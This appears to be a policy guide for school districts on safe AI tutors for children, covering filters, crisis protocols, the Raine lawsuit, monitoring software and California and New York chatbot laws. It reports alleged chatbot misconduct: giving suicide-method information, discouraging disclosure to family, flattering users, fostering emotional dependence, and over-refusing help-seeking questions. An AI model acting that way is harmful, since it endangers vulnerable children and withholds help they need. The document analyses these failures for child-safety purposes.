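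Slang is hard to filter because it changes quickly and its meaning depends on the speaker. "Let him cook", for example, can be praise or mockery. *Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested four language models on 100 recent expressions used by children and found serious failures to recognise disguised harassment and manipulation. Those models and expressions are now old, but the problem will return with each new set of expressions. A classifier that follows a written policy has an advantage because the provider can add a new term to the policy in minutes. Pupils and teachers are the best source of new terms.

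Most of these results come from tests of the models that write the answers. A stand-alone filter can have quite different weaknesses, so a provider should ask its filter vendor for error rates on children's messages, broken down by age and language.

A finished product can fail even when its parts work. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls with a simulated teenage account in November 2025. The institute found that the account was exposed to risky content and that settings were slow to take effect. The test predates ChatGPT for Teens, but OpenAI still cautions that some changes apply only to new conversations. A district that tightens a filter should therefore check that the change also applies to chats pupils have already started.

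### What a second filter adds

Suppose 200 of the district's 200,000 daily messages are harmful. A filter misses 10% of the harmful messages and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The provider adds a second filter with the same error rates and blocks a message if either filter flags it.

The chance that both filters miss a harmful message is the chance that one misses it, multiplied by the chance that the other misses it when the first has. If each filter misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of harmful messages (10% × 10%) and at least one will wrongly block 1.99% of harmless messages (1 − 0.99 × 0.99).

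| Rule | Harmful messages missed per day | Harmless messages blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 20 | 1,998 |
| Two filters, block if either flags | 2 | 3,976 |
| Two filters, block only if both flag | 38 | 20 |

With the "either" rule, about 95% of the blocked messages are harmless, and the average pupil has a harmless message blocked every two and a half days. Pupils would soon learn to ignore the warnings or use another chatbot.

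Real filters rarely make independent errors. Both may miss a message in unfamiliar slang or in Urdu for the same reason. If the second filter misses half of the messages that the first one misses, the two together miss 5%, or 10 messages a day. If it misses all of them, it catches nothing new. Filters with a common origin are especially likely to share weaknesses. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that the classifier Aegis-Guard is a retrained version of Llama Guard, so a provider that buys both should expect them to miss more messages together than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The provider can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same harmful messages and counting those that pass both.

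Combining different kinds of protection helps more than relying on one. A list of approved sources still works when a child uses slang, and reviewing a whole conversation can catch problems that checking messages one at a time would miss.

The rule should also vary by subject. For sexual images, it makes sense to block anything that either filter flags, because withholding a harmless picture hardly affects a maths and writing tutor. For written questions about drugs, war or puberty, the provider should block only when both filters flag the message, and let the main model give a careful answer when only one does. This misses more harmful messages, but the model's training and instructions still apply to those that pass.

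### When filters block too much

Schools have decades of experience with filters that hide useful information. Richardson and colleagues (2002) tested filtering software for *JAMA* and the Kaiser Family Foundation. Moving from the least to the most restrictive settings raised the share of pornographic sites blocked from 87% to 91%, and the share of health sites blocked from 1.4% to 24%. Even the least restrictive settings blocked around 10% of the health sites found with search terms such as "condoms" and "gay".

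These were website filters, and modern classifiers are far better at using context, but the problem has continued in schools. In 2024 the news organisation The Markup used districts' own records to report that schools were blocking sex education, abortion information and support for LGBTQ teenagers, including suicide-prevention sites. In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), a federal judge in Missouri ordered a district to stop using a filter that blocked websites supportive of LGBT people but generally allowed hostile ones.

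Language classifiers can also treat minority pupils unfairly by flagging their writing as offensive more often. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models of the time were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. A newer classifier may not have this bias, but the vendor should have to show that it doesn't.

In California, over-blocking can interfere with lessons that the state requires. Schools must teach sexual health at least once in middle school and once in high school, and social science lessons must include the contributions of LGBT Americans, among other groups. A tutor that refuses to discuss contraception or the gay rights movement could not help with those lessons. Blocking all violent content would cause a similar problem in history, because pupils cannot write honestly about slavery or the Holocaust without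 discussing violence.

A refusal can also harm a child who needs help. When Arif and colleagues gave models no sign that a child was asking, the models refused without offering guidance in a quarter of all answers, and in 84% of answers to questions about self-harm. *CR4T* (2026) warns that filters built around refusal may discourage adolescents from seeking help, and proposes rewriting unsuitable answers instead. For the 15-year-old, a rewrite could remove a detail about doses and keep the overdose advice. Rewriting takes longer than blocking and can introduce mistakes, so the output classifier should check the new version too.

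Ambrose advises policymakers to avoid content restrictions and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The warning about cutting children off from useful tools is sound, but parental controls are a poor replacement in a classroom, where one lesson has to work for 30 families. It would be better to restrict content narrowly and check what the restrictions block. Making a model safer also does not always make it less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

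### Measuring and correcting wrongful blocks

A provider that tests only with harmful messages will never discover over-blocking. It also needs a set of questions that the tutor ought to answer, written with teachers, school nurses and pupils. The set should cover sex education, drugs, wars, slavery, religion, novels with difficult themes, and requests for support made by LGBTQ pupils and other minorities. If the filters block none of 300 such questions, the provider can be about 95% confident that they block fewer than 1% of similar questions. To make the same claim about LGBTQ pupils' questions alone, the provider needs 300 of those.

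Testing a filter with matched pairs of prompts reveals unequal treatment. For example, a tester writes "help me find sources on the history of labour rights", changes "labour" to "gay", and compares the results. The same method works for religions, nationalities, dialects and languages. A filter that blocks one version of a prompt much more often than the other needs correcting, even if its overall error rate is low.

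Tests cannot cover everything pupils ask, so staff should also review a random sample of messages blocked in real use. In the example with two filters, the "either" rule would block about 4,170 messages a day. Staff could not read them all, but reading 200 a week, with names removed, would show which subjects cause most of the mistakes. The platform should record the subject and the rule that caused each block. Pupils should also have a button to report a mistake without explaining themselves to a teacher, because a pupil who asked about being gay, for example, may not want to raise it in class.

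Once staff find a wrongful block, they can make the policy more precise, raise the threshold for that category or add an approved source. They should then rerun both the harmless and the harmful test sets, since a change that improves results on one can worsen results on the other. Teachers also need a quicker way to unblock material. A history teacher starting a unit on the Holocaust should be able to relax the violence filter for one class for two weeks, while the limits on sexual material and self-harm stay in place.

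## Responding to signs of self-harm or abuse

The provider needs a crisis protocol, a documented set of steps for getting a pupil to a person who can help if she tells the tutor that she wants to die or that someone at home hits her. Filters are not enough because they limit what the tutor writes but don't help a child who is already in danger.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, mostly for homework. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product, among other claims.

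In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April, but the system never stopped a conversation. It also gave his last photograph a risk score of 0%, although he had written about suicide for months. The parents also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to help write a suicide note.

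None of this is proven. OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it, Claims Journal (2025) reports. The company says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. A lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the Raines' and other families' cases as still under way in San Francisco.

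The two accounts are compatible on one point, since software could have both flagged hundreds of messages and suggested help a hundred times. If so, the weakness was that neither brought in another person. OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). A protocol that only tells a child to talk to someone depends on the child doing so and on that person understanding how serious the situation is.

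The case also concerns whether a chatbot should keep talking. TIME reports that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024 the company changed them so that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" but must not encourage self-harm. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI relaxed the rule to keep users engaged. But refusing outright can leave a child alone just after she has asked for help. A school's AI tutor can avoid both problems by stopping the lesson, declining to discuss methods of self-harm, and continuing the conversation only to connect her with a person.

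### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states' examples include chatbots that assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it.

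The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users are children. They say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings help make it falsely appear safe, and that some safeguards are easy to get around.

OpenAI has replied that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to Bernard and Hendrix. In June, after several states had opened an investigation, it told reporters that ChatGPT now had "a more protective experience for minors", PBS reported. The states have to prove what the company knew or promised earlier, and later improvements don't settle that. The suits are also a warning to platform providers about marketing, because if a brochure promises that the tutor "keeps every child safe", a prosecutor can compare that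 promise with the provider's own alert logs.

### How current models answer children in crisis

In recent tests for CAREBench, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues gave seven leading models 500 prompts on child safety. The share of unacceptable answers ranged from 2% to 58% across the models. An answer could fail by accepting a child's disclosure of suicidal thoughts without referring the child to help. A clinical psychologist judged answers in the mental-health categories, and a panel of language models calibrated with human ratings did the final scoring.

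These failure rates cover more than crisis messages. Eight of the benchmark's 12 categories concern people who use AI to harm children, and the failures varied by category. Some of the tested models, such as GPT-5.4, also have successors. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did well on most self-harm cases in the OpenAI tests described earlier, but less well when simulated users tried to provoke bad answers.

Even the better results are too weak to rely on alone. If the example district's pupils sent 20 messages a day that signalled real danger, a 2% failure rate would produce a bad answer every two or three days. When the platform's detector finds a likely crisis, the platform should therefore take over from the model and respond with wording clinicians have approved.

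### A crisis protocol, step by step

Suppose a 13-year-old in the district types on a Tuesday evening, "can u just finish my essay, i wont be here friday and nobody will care". She may be going on a trip, or she may be thinking of suicide.

To detect signs of self-harm or abuse, the software should read each message together with the recent conversation. Earlier messages might show that a student is visiting her father, or that she has felt hopeless for weeks. The software should check separately for self-harm, abuse and threats to others, because each needs a different response.

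**The immediate answer.** The tutor should stop helping with the essay and ask plainly. Asking a child about suicide does not put the idea in her head. It might write:

> Let's pause the essay. When you say you won't be here Friday, do you mean you're thinking about hurting yourself or ending your life? If you are, please call or text 988 now, and a person will answer. If you're in danger right now, call 911 or go to an adult near you. This tutor is a computer program, so someone from the school may check on you too.

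The answer does not promise secrecy, diagnose her or invite her to tell the tutor more.

In the United States, the tutor should show a button for 988, the national suicide and crisis line, and keep it on the screen. Many pupils will be on a laptop without a phone, so the button should also open the line's web chat. The district has to test this on a pupil's laptop, since the district's network filter may block the page. During school hours, the tutor should also give the counsellor's name and location.

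**Human review.** A trained person then reads the flagged message and enough of the conversation to understand it. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version of these steps at Alongside, a company that sells a wellness chatbot to schools. When the software detects a possible risk, the chatbot asks the pupil whether it has understood her correctly. If she says yes, it asks about severity, refers her to a hotline such as 988 and helps her write a safety plan, while the system sends staff an email and a text message. If she says no, a member of the clinical team checks the chat within 24 hours.

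Checking the denials is sensible because a frightened child may click "no", but 24 hours is too long to wait if she was telling the truth the first time. A district could ask for review within 15 minutes when the detector is highly confident, whatever she clicks, and by the next morning for weaker signs, such as the 10-year-old's daily stomach aches. The study did not test whether Alongside's alerts prevented harm, and some of its authors work for the company.

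If the reviewer thinks the danger is real, somebody has to tell an adult who can reach the child. The district should name that adult in advance, with a substitute for nights, weekends and holidays, because an email sent to a counsellor at 8:40 in the evening will probably go unread until morning. FERPA lets a school share information from pupil records without consent when others need it to protect someone in an emergency.

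The provider should record when the alert arrived, who read it, what they decided and whom they contacted. It should store the conversation separately from ordinary chats. Adam's Law may require the provider to keep some of these records for three years.

### What Adam's Law requires when danger is imminent

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law will require operators of companion chatbots that children use to have a documented crisis protocol with a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things, according to the text published by CalMatters:

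- Notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the notice does not risk serious harm to the child. The operator must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
- Give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

The operator may both notify a parent and provide the direct connection, and for a family product it usually should. But the direct connection alone satisfies the law, even if no adult who knows the child is told. A school's AI tutor that has no parent accounts can comply only this way. The law does not require notice to the school either, so a district that wants its counsellor called has to put that in the contract.

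An operator that knows from a child's conversations that she has seriously harmed herself must notify a parent "if practicable", unless it has already given notice of the threat. This further duty applies even without a linked account, but it omits the exception for children whom a notice would endanger. An operator could argue that a dangerous notice is not practicable, but the legislature should have made that explicit.

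### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 20 of the district's 200,000 daily messages signal real danger. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce 19 true alerts (20 × 0.95) and about 1,000 false ones (199,980 × 0.005), so only about 2% of its alerts would be real. Real danger is so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary messages produces far more false alerts than true ones. If only two messages a day signaled real danger, about one alert in 500 would be real.

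Reading 1,019 alerts a day at three minutes each would take 51 hours. Sending the alerts straight to families would be worse, because the average pupil's parents would get 18 false warnings in a 180-day school year and would soon stop reading them.

A second stage can remove most of the false alerts before a person sees them. For example, a language model could read each flagged message along with the conversation and the assignment. It would then recognise that a pupil who wrote about two teenagers killing themselves was summarising *Romeo and Juliet*. Suppose this stage passes on 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones:

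| Design | Real messages reaching staff per day | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | Real messages missed per day | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 19 | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 51 hours |
| Detector and second stage | 18 | 50 | 27% | 2 | 3.4 hours |
| More sensitive detector and second stage | 19 | 200 | 9% | 1 | 11 hours |

The second stage also protects privacy, because staff read 68 conversations a day instead of 1,019. But it doubles the number of real messages missed. The last row shows how to avoid most of these added misses. Because the second stage removes so many false alerts, the provider can set the first detector to catch 99% of real messages, even though it then wrongly flags 2% of the rest. This is probably the better design, since a provider that serves many districts and can share reviewers between them can afford 11 hours of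 review a day.

All these rates are invented, and the second stage may do worse on the messages that matter most, such as hints about trouble at home. But a child in crisis will often send more than one message, so the system may still identify the child after missing one. The software should group alerts by pupil, so that a reviewer sees five worrying messages together rather than as five separate cases.

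### What monitoring software has done in schools

American schools have tried alerts like these for years, with software that scans pupils' emails, documents and searches. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) cites a New York Times investigation which found that almost half of American schoolchildren were monitored this way for signs of self-harm.

Monitoring companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from public records. For *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), the Associated Press analysed more than 1,200 alerts that the company Gaggle sent to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. One student says the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the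 words "mental health". Officials did not dismiss the other third or so, which is a much better rate than 2%, but those alerts did not necessarily involve a child in real danger.

There is some evidence that the software helps. Lawrence officials say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and educators elsewhere say it has saved lives. These reports deserve to be taken seriously because the people who make them have often dealt with the child directly. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these children would have received help anyway.

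Most of the harm to pupils comes from what adults do with an alert. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have needed urgent care, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember these involuntary examinations as traumatic. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke in a school chat. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, and he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

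The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which opposes this software, cites a RAND study that found districts decide for themselves how to respond to alerts. EFF says schools short of mental health staff often pass the alerts to the police. A district should therefore not buy an alert system until it has people to respond, and it should prohibit automatic forwarding to the police. A trained reviewer can still call 911 when a child is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach her in time. Some states also require schools to report certain threats of violence.

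### When to tell a parent

Parents often don't know that their child is at risk. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) cite research in which 35% to 43% of young people who had harmed themselves or thought about it had never told their parents. Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 parents who had received an alert from the monitoring app MMGuardian. For 32% of them, the alert was how they first learned of a possible risk, and 72% said it had brought them closer to their child.

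These results favour notification, but they come from a sample skewed towards it. The parents had paid for the app, and the researchers left out those who were not concerned by the alert. They also did not ask the children, who may have felt differently about the alert. Burke and colleagues also warn that a child who has a bad experience of disclosure may be at greater risk and less likely to tell anyone again.

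When a child is in imminent danger, the school should usually tell a parent, who can stay with the child, remove dangerous things from the house and take the child to a doctor. The child's privacy still matters in deciding how much to tell the parent. The school's notice can say that it is worried about the child's safety tonight, what to do and whom to call, without including a transcript. If a 15-year-old wrote that he wanted to die because classmates had found out he was gay, his parents need to know about the danger, but the school does not need to tell them he is gay.

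In some homes, telling a parent makes the danger worse. The pupil may have written that her father beats her when she causes trouble, or that her parents would throw her out if they learned about her girlfriend. Software cannot reliably judge whether this is a risk, so a person should check the conversation for signs of danger at home before the provider notifies a parent. The school may know things the provider does not, such as a court order that bars one parent from contact. If notifying a parent seems unsafe, the reviewer should instead contact the counsellor, another trusted adult or the child welfare agency, and stay in touch with the child through the crisis line or the school until someone reaches her.

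Pupils should know about all this before they use the tutor. Adam's Law requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. A school should tell every pupil, in words a 9-year-old can understand, that adults may read a chat if somebody might get hurt. Some pupils will then write less about their feelings. That is a real drawback, but it is better than letting a child believe a chat is secret and find out during a crisis that it isn't.

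### Disclosures of abuse and the duty to report

The crisis protocol in Adam's Law covers suicide and self-harm, but not abuse. The law leaves the response to a disclosure of abuse to the provider and the school. A provider that reuses its suicide protocol for abuse could alert the abuser, who may be the linked parent. Alerts about abuse at home should therefore never go to a parent automatically.

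Consider again the child who mentions, while asking about her volcano project, that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry. The tutor should not question her about what happened. Repeated or leading questions can distort a child's account and make a later investigation harder. A short answer is enough:

> Thank you for telling me about your arm. If someone hurts you, it is not your fault. An adult at school can help, so this message is going to Ms. Ortiz, the counselor. If you don't feel safe right now, call 911 or go to an adult you trust.

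If the provider cannot guarantee that Ms. Ortiz will get the message, the tutor must not say so.

Once a staff member reads the message, they may be legally required to report it. In California, teachers, counsellors and nearly all other public school employees are mandated reporters. If they know of abuse or reasonably suspect it, they must call the police or the county child welfare agency immediately, or as soon as practicable, and send a written report within 36 hours. They do not need proof, and forwarding the alert to the principal does not fulfil the duty. Failing to report is a crime. Other states have similar laws, but the deadlines and the people required to report vary.

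Software is not a mandated reporter, and the platform provider's ordinary employees usually aren't either, though licensed clinicians it hires to review alerts may be. Federal law separately requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. When a child discloses abuse, the provider should quickly send the child's exact words and the time of the disclosure to a trained school employee. It should not wait until it is sure that abuse happened, because deciding that is the investigators' job. During the summer, when the school counsellor may be away, the provider needs another named contact or should call the child welfare agency itself.

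The 10-year-old's stomach aches alone are not enough for a report. They could come from anxiety about a new school, an illness or something worse, such as abuse. A counsellor who talks to her may learn which, so the alert is most useful if it leads to that conversation.

A parent who uses their right to see a child's chats may find one in which the child accuses them of abuse. California keeps the abuse report confidential, but the chat that led to it may still appear in an ordinary download of the pupil's history. The provider should store such chats separately and send any request for them to a named person in the district, who can consult the district's lawyers and the child welfare agency before releasing anything.

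## Limiting emotional attachment and time spent

Pupils in trouble are more likely to confide in an AI tutor that seems friendly, which makes their problems easier for a crisis protocol to detect. But a tutor that seems caring can also take the place of people who care about them. The provider therefore has to decide how warm the tutor should be and how long pupils may spend with it.

### How a chatbot fosters attachment

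A chatbot encourages attachment most directly by claiming to have feelings. If an AI tutor writes "I was worried about you", a child may respond as she would to a worried person, even if she knows it is software. Flattery also encourages attachment by making the chat more pleasant than one with a friend, who will sometimes disagree. A chatbot can flatter users even if nobody designed it to, because companies often train language models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

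Some chatbots suggest a special bond, with phrases such as "nobody gets you like I do". The bond is easier to believe in when the chatbot remembers personal matters. A tutor that asks a 10-year-old about the grandmother he mentioned three weeks earlier seems to have been thinking about her. Prompts to return, such as an "I miss our chats" notification, can then turn occasional use into a habit.

Developers can add all of these features to a learning product for reasons that sound educational, such as building confidence or encouraging practice. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, notes that students may confide in a responsive chatbot, even one introduced as a support tool.

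### What studies of minors show

Estimates of how many minors use chatbots for company depend on what counts as a companion. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* found that 72% of teenagers had tried one and about a third had used one for social interaction, including role play and conversation practice. The survey covered 1,060 teenagers and also counted general tools such as ChatGPT as companions, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Using a narrower measure, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation.

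The best evidence on wording comes from an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*. They showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two chats about a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote in a "relational" style, saying that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it used a "transparent" style, offering similar advice while stating that AI has no feelings. The children rated both from 1 to 5:

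| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

The researchers estimated that style accounted for 25% of the relevant variation in closeness, but only 1% to 4% in the other ratings. These percentages are hard to compare because the researchers did not adjust every rating for the same background factors. The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, but the styles may still have differed in helpfulness, especially as the raw gap was larger than the one for trust.

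Among those who stated a preference, 67% of the children and 53% of the parents chose the relational style. Children who preferred it were more anxious than those who preferred the transparent style, and their family relationships were worse by about half a standard deviation. So the children most drawn to a warm chatbot may be those with the least support elsewhere. However, only about 35 children preferred the transparent style, so this comparison is rather uncertain.

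The experiment shows that wording changes how close a child feels to a chatbot. It cannot show whether that feeling lasts or does harm, because the children read only two short chats. The relational version also combined several features, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of praise from that of promises to be there.

Surveys cover real use but cannot separate cause from effect. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. AI may make children lonelier, lonely children may use more AI, or something else may cause both. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, a quarter sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. But only 5% of all the children would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, compared with 14% of those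 who often felt lonely.

Long-term evidence is rare. The research review describes a randomised study lasting several weeks in which some patterns of use seemed to go with more loneliness and reliance, and others with short-term relief. The review does not focus on minors. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and found accounts of emotional dependence and harm to schoolwork and social life. People who post about a problem are not typical users, so these accounts show what can happen but not how often.

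This evidence is enough to justify changing a tutor's wording, which takes little effort, but it does not show that a friendly maths tutor makes children lonely.

### Withdrawn products, a federal inquiry and toys

Companies and regulators have acted without waiting for better studies. In November 2025, after several families had sued over harm to their children, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited those users to two hours a day. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, but would still let them use its general assistant. Both companies restricted AI companionship but let teenagers use AI in other ways.

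The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the owner of Character.AI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry imposes no rules on AI tutors, but a school district could ask its provider the same questions, beginning with whether the company treats longer sessions as a sign of success.

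California has gone further with toys. CalMatters reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16. A tutor on a school laptop is not a toy in the ordinary sense, but a provider that wants to put its tutor in a talking robot for 9-year-olds should check the law's definition before designing the robot.

### Relationship rules in California, New York and the AFT standard

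If the tutor counts as a companion chatbot, Adam's Law will apply to how it talks about itself and the child. Under the text published by CalMatters, from 1 July 2027 its operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it from:

- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child
- claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship
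- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

The operator must also turn off push notifications by default and repeat the notice that the child is talking to AI during long conversations.

New York's S9051B has no time limits, but its 12 categories of prohibited features cover more of an ordinary conversation. The table summarises the text published by the New York State Senate and compares it with California's:

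| New York prohibits | Closest rule in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Nearly the same |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or an authority role | Narrower: romance and claims of a special bond |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | No general ban |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Only if disproportionate |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | No direct equivalent |
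| Using health or personal details from over 12 hours ago or an earlier session | Memory off by default, but a parent can turn it on |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | AI notices; no claims of sentience |
| Other companionship or deceptive features that the attorney general lists in regulations | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Similar |
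| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | Similar on secrecy and help |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Partly covered by the rule on breaks and returning |
| Sexually explicit material | Similar |

A single bad reply does not necessarily break California's law, because the law requires reasonable measures. One reply might be enough under New York's law, whose definition covers a feature that produces a prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction.

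New York's memory rule could also interfere with safety. To detect that a pupil has seemed hopeless for three weeks, a system has to use information about her mental health from earlier sessions, and the rule has no exception for this use. A provider could argue that a separate safety detector is not a feature of the companion, but it should ask the attorney general's office before relying on that argument. The ban on unprompted emotional questions is less of a problem. If a pupil writes that she "wont be here friday", asking whether she is thinking of suicide is a direct response to her message.

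The AFT standard, published by the National Academy for AI Instruction, is shorter. It bars companion-style features "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency", simulate friendship, encourage sensitive disclosures or keep pupils engaged for longer than the task requires. This last limit suits teaching well because it allows a pupil to spend 90 minutes on a hard essay. The standard's weakness is the word "designed", because a provider can say that it never intended pupils to become attached. A district could write "designed or likely" in its own contract.

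### Rewriting three warm replies

The tutor can be encouraging under all three sets of rules if it comments on the work and doesn't talk about itself. The second situation below comes from Kim and colleagues' experiment.

| Situation | Too warm | Better |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil solves 3/8 + 1/4 on her third try | "I'm so proud of you! You're the smartest student I know." | "Yes, 5/8. You changed 1/4 to 2/8 before adding, which fixed the mistake in your last try. The next one uses thirds." |
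| A pupil's group ignored her ideas | "That makes me so sad. I understand you even when they don't. You can tell me anything." | "It's hard when people ignore your ideas. You could ask for two minutes tomorrow to explain one. If it keeps happening, talk to your teacher or another adult you trust." |
| A pupil has to leave | "Already? I'll miss you! Come back tonight and tell me how things are at your grandma's." | "This is a good place to stop. You've finished everything except the last paragraph." |

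In the first warm reply, the agent claims to have a feeling and flatters the pupil. The better reply tells her what she did right, so she can do it again. Inflated praise may also be poor teaching. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Eddie Brummelman and colleagues found that it made children with low self-esteem less willing to take on challenges.

In the second, the tutor claims to understand her in a special way and invites her to confide in it instead of in people. Its replacement still acknowledges that she is upset. If notices at the start of the session and at intervals afterwards make clear that the tutor is AI, it doesn't need to add, as the chatbot in the experiment did, that it has no feelings.

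The third makes leaving feel unkind and presses her to return. It also uses a personal detail from an earlier session, which is unlawful in New York. The provider can include pairs like these in the tutor's instructions, since examples convey the intended tone to a model more clearly than the word "friendly" does.

### When homework takes longer than an hour

By default, Adam's Law limits a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. As with memory, only a parent with a linked account can change these limits, so they are fixed in a school without parent accounts. The legislature seems to have had home use in mind.

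Most pupils in the example district would rarely reach these limits. At two minutes per message, the average of 20 messages takes 40 minutes. But time in lessons also counts, so a pupil who uses the tutor for 45 minutes in maths and 40 minutes in English has 35 minutes of the two-hour daily limit left for homework. The daily limit covers all companion chatbots under one operator's control, so a provider cannot avoid it by selling the maths and writing tutors as separate products. A pupil can still switch to another company's chatbot, which has its own two-hour limit.

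Suppose a 14-year-old starts an essay with the tutor at 7 p.m. The tutor should warn her at 7:50 and suggest choosing one last question. At 8:00 the chat should close, but her essay, worksheet and earlier feedback should stay open so that she can keep writing. The law allows this because it limits time with the chatbot, not time in an ordinary text editor. The button for the 988 crisis line should also keep working, because a child may need it just after the chat closes.

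The law does not specify how long a break between sessions must last. Ten minutes seems defensible, while a ten-second pause would make the limit meaningless. Pupils with disabilities may need more time, so the provider should keep dictation and read-aloud tools outside the chatbot, where the time limit does not apply. The district should also check whether a pupil's legal right to extra support requires another arrangement.

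A time limit is a crude way to prevent attachment. The research review suggests that outcomes depend partly on whether someone uses a chatbot for practical or emotional purposes, and the law's time limit treats an hour spent learning fractions the same as an hour spent confiding in the chatbot. However, anyone can check the limit with a test account, and software can enforce it without analysing a child's feelings.

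### Are the rules too vague, and does good teaching need warmth?

Industry groups objected that New York's bill was too vague to follow. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in its *Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026) that companies could not tell in advance what counted as flattery or as "matters personal to the user". The Business Council of New York State warned that an AI tutor could break the law by writing, "I think you did a great job on that answer."

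Some of this criticism concerns wording that legislators later changed. The original bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), banned "I", "my" and "me", and the final law does not. But the final law prohibits all flattery, whereas the bill prohibited it only if the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The final law also keeps the ban on personal opinions, so the Business Council's example is still fair. Even "This is a good place to stop" is arguably an opinion, though a prosecutor seems unlikely to sue over it.

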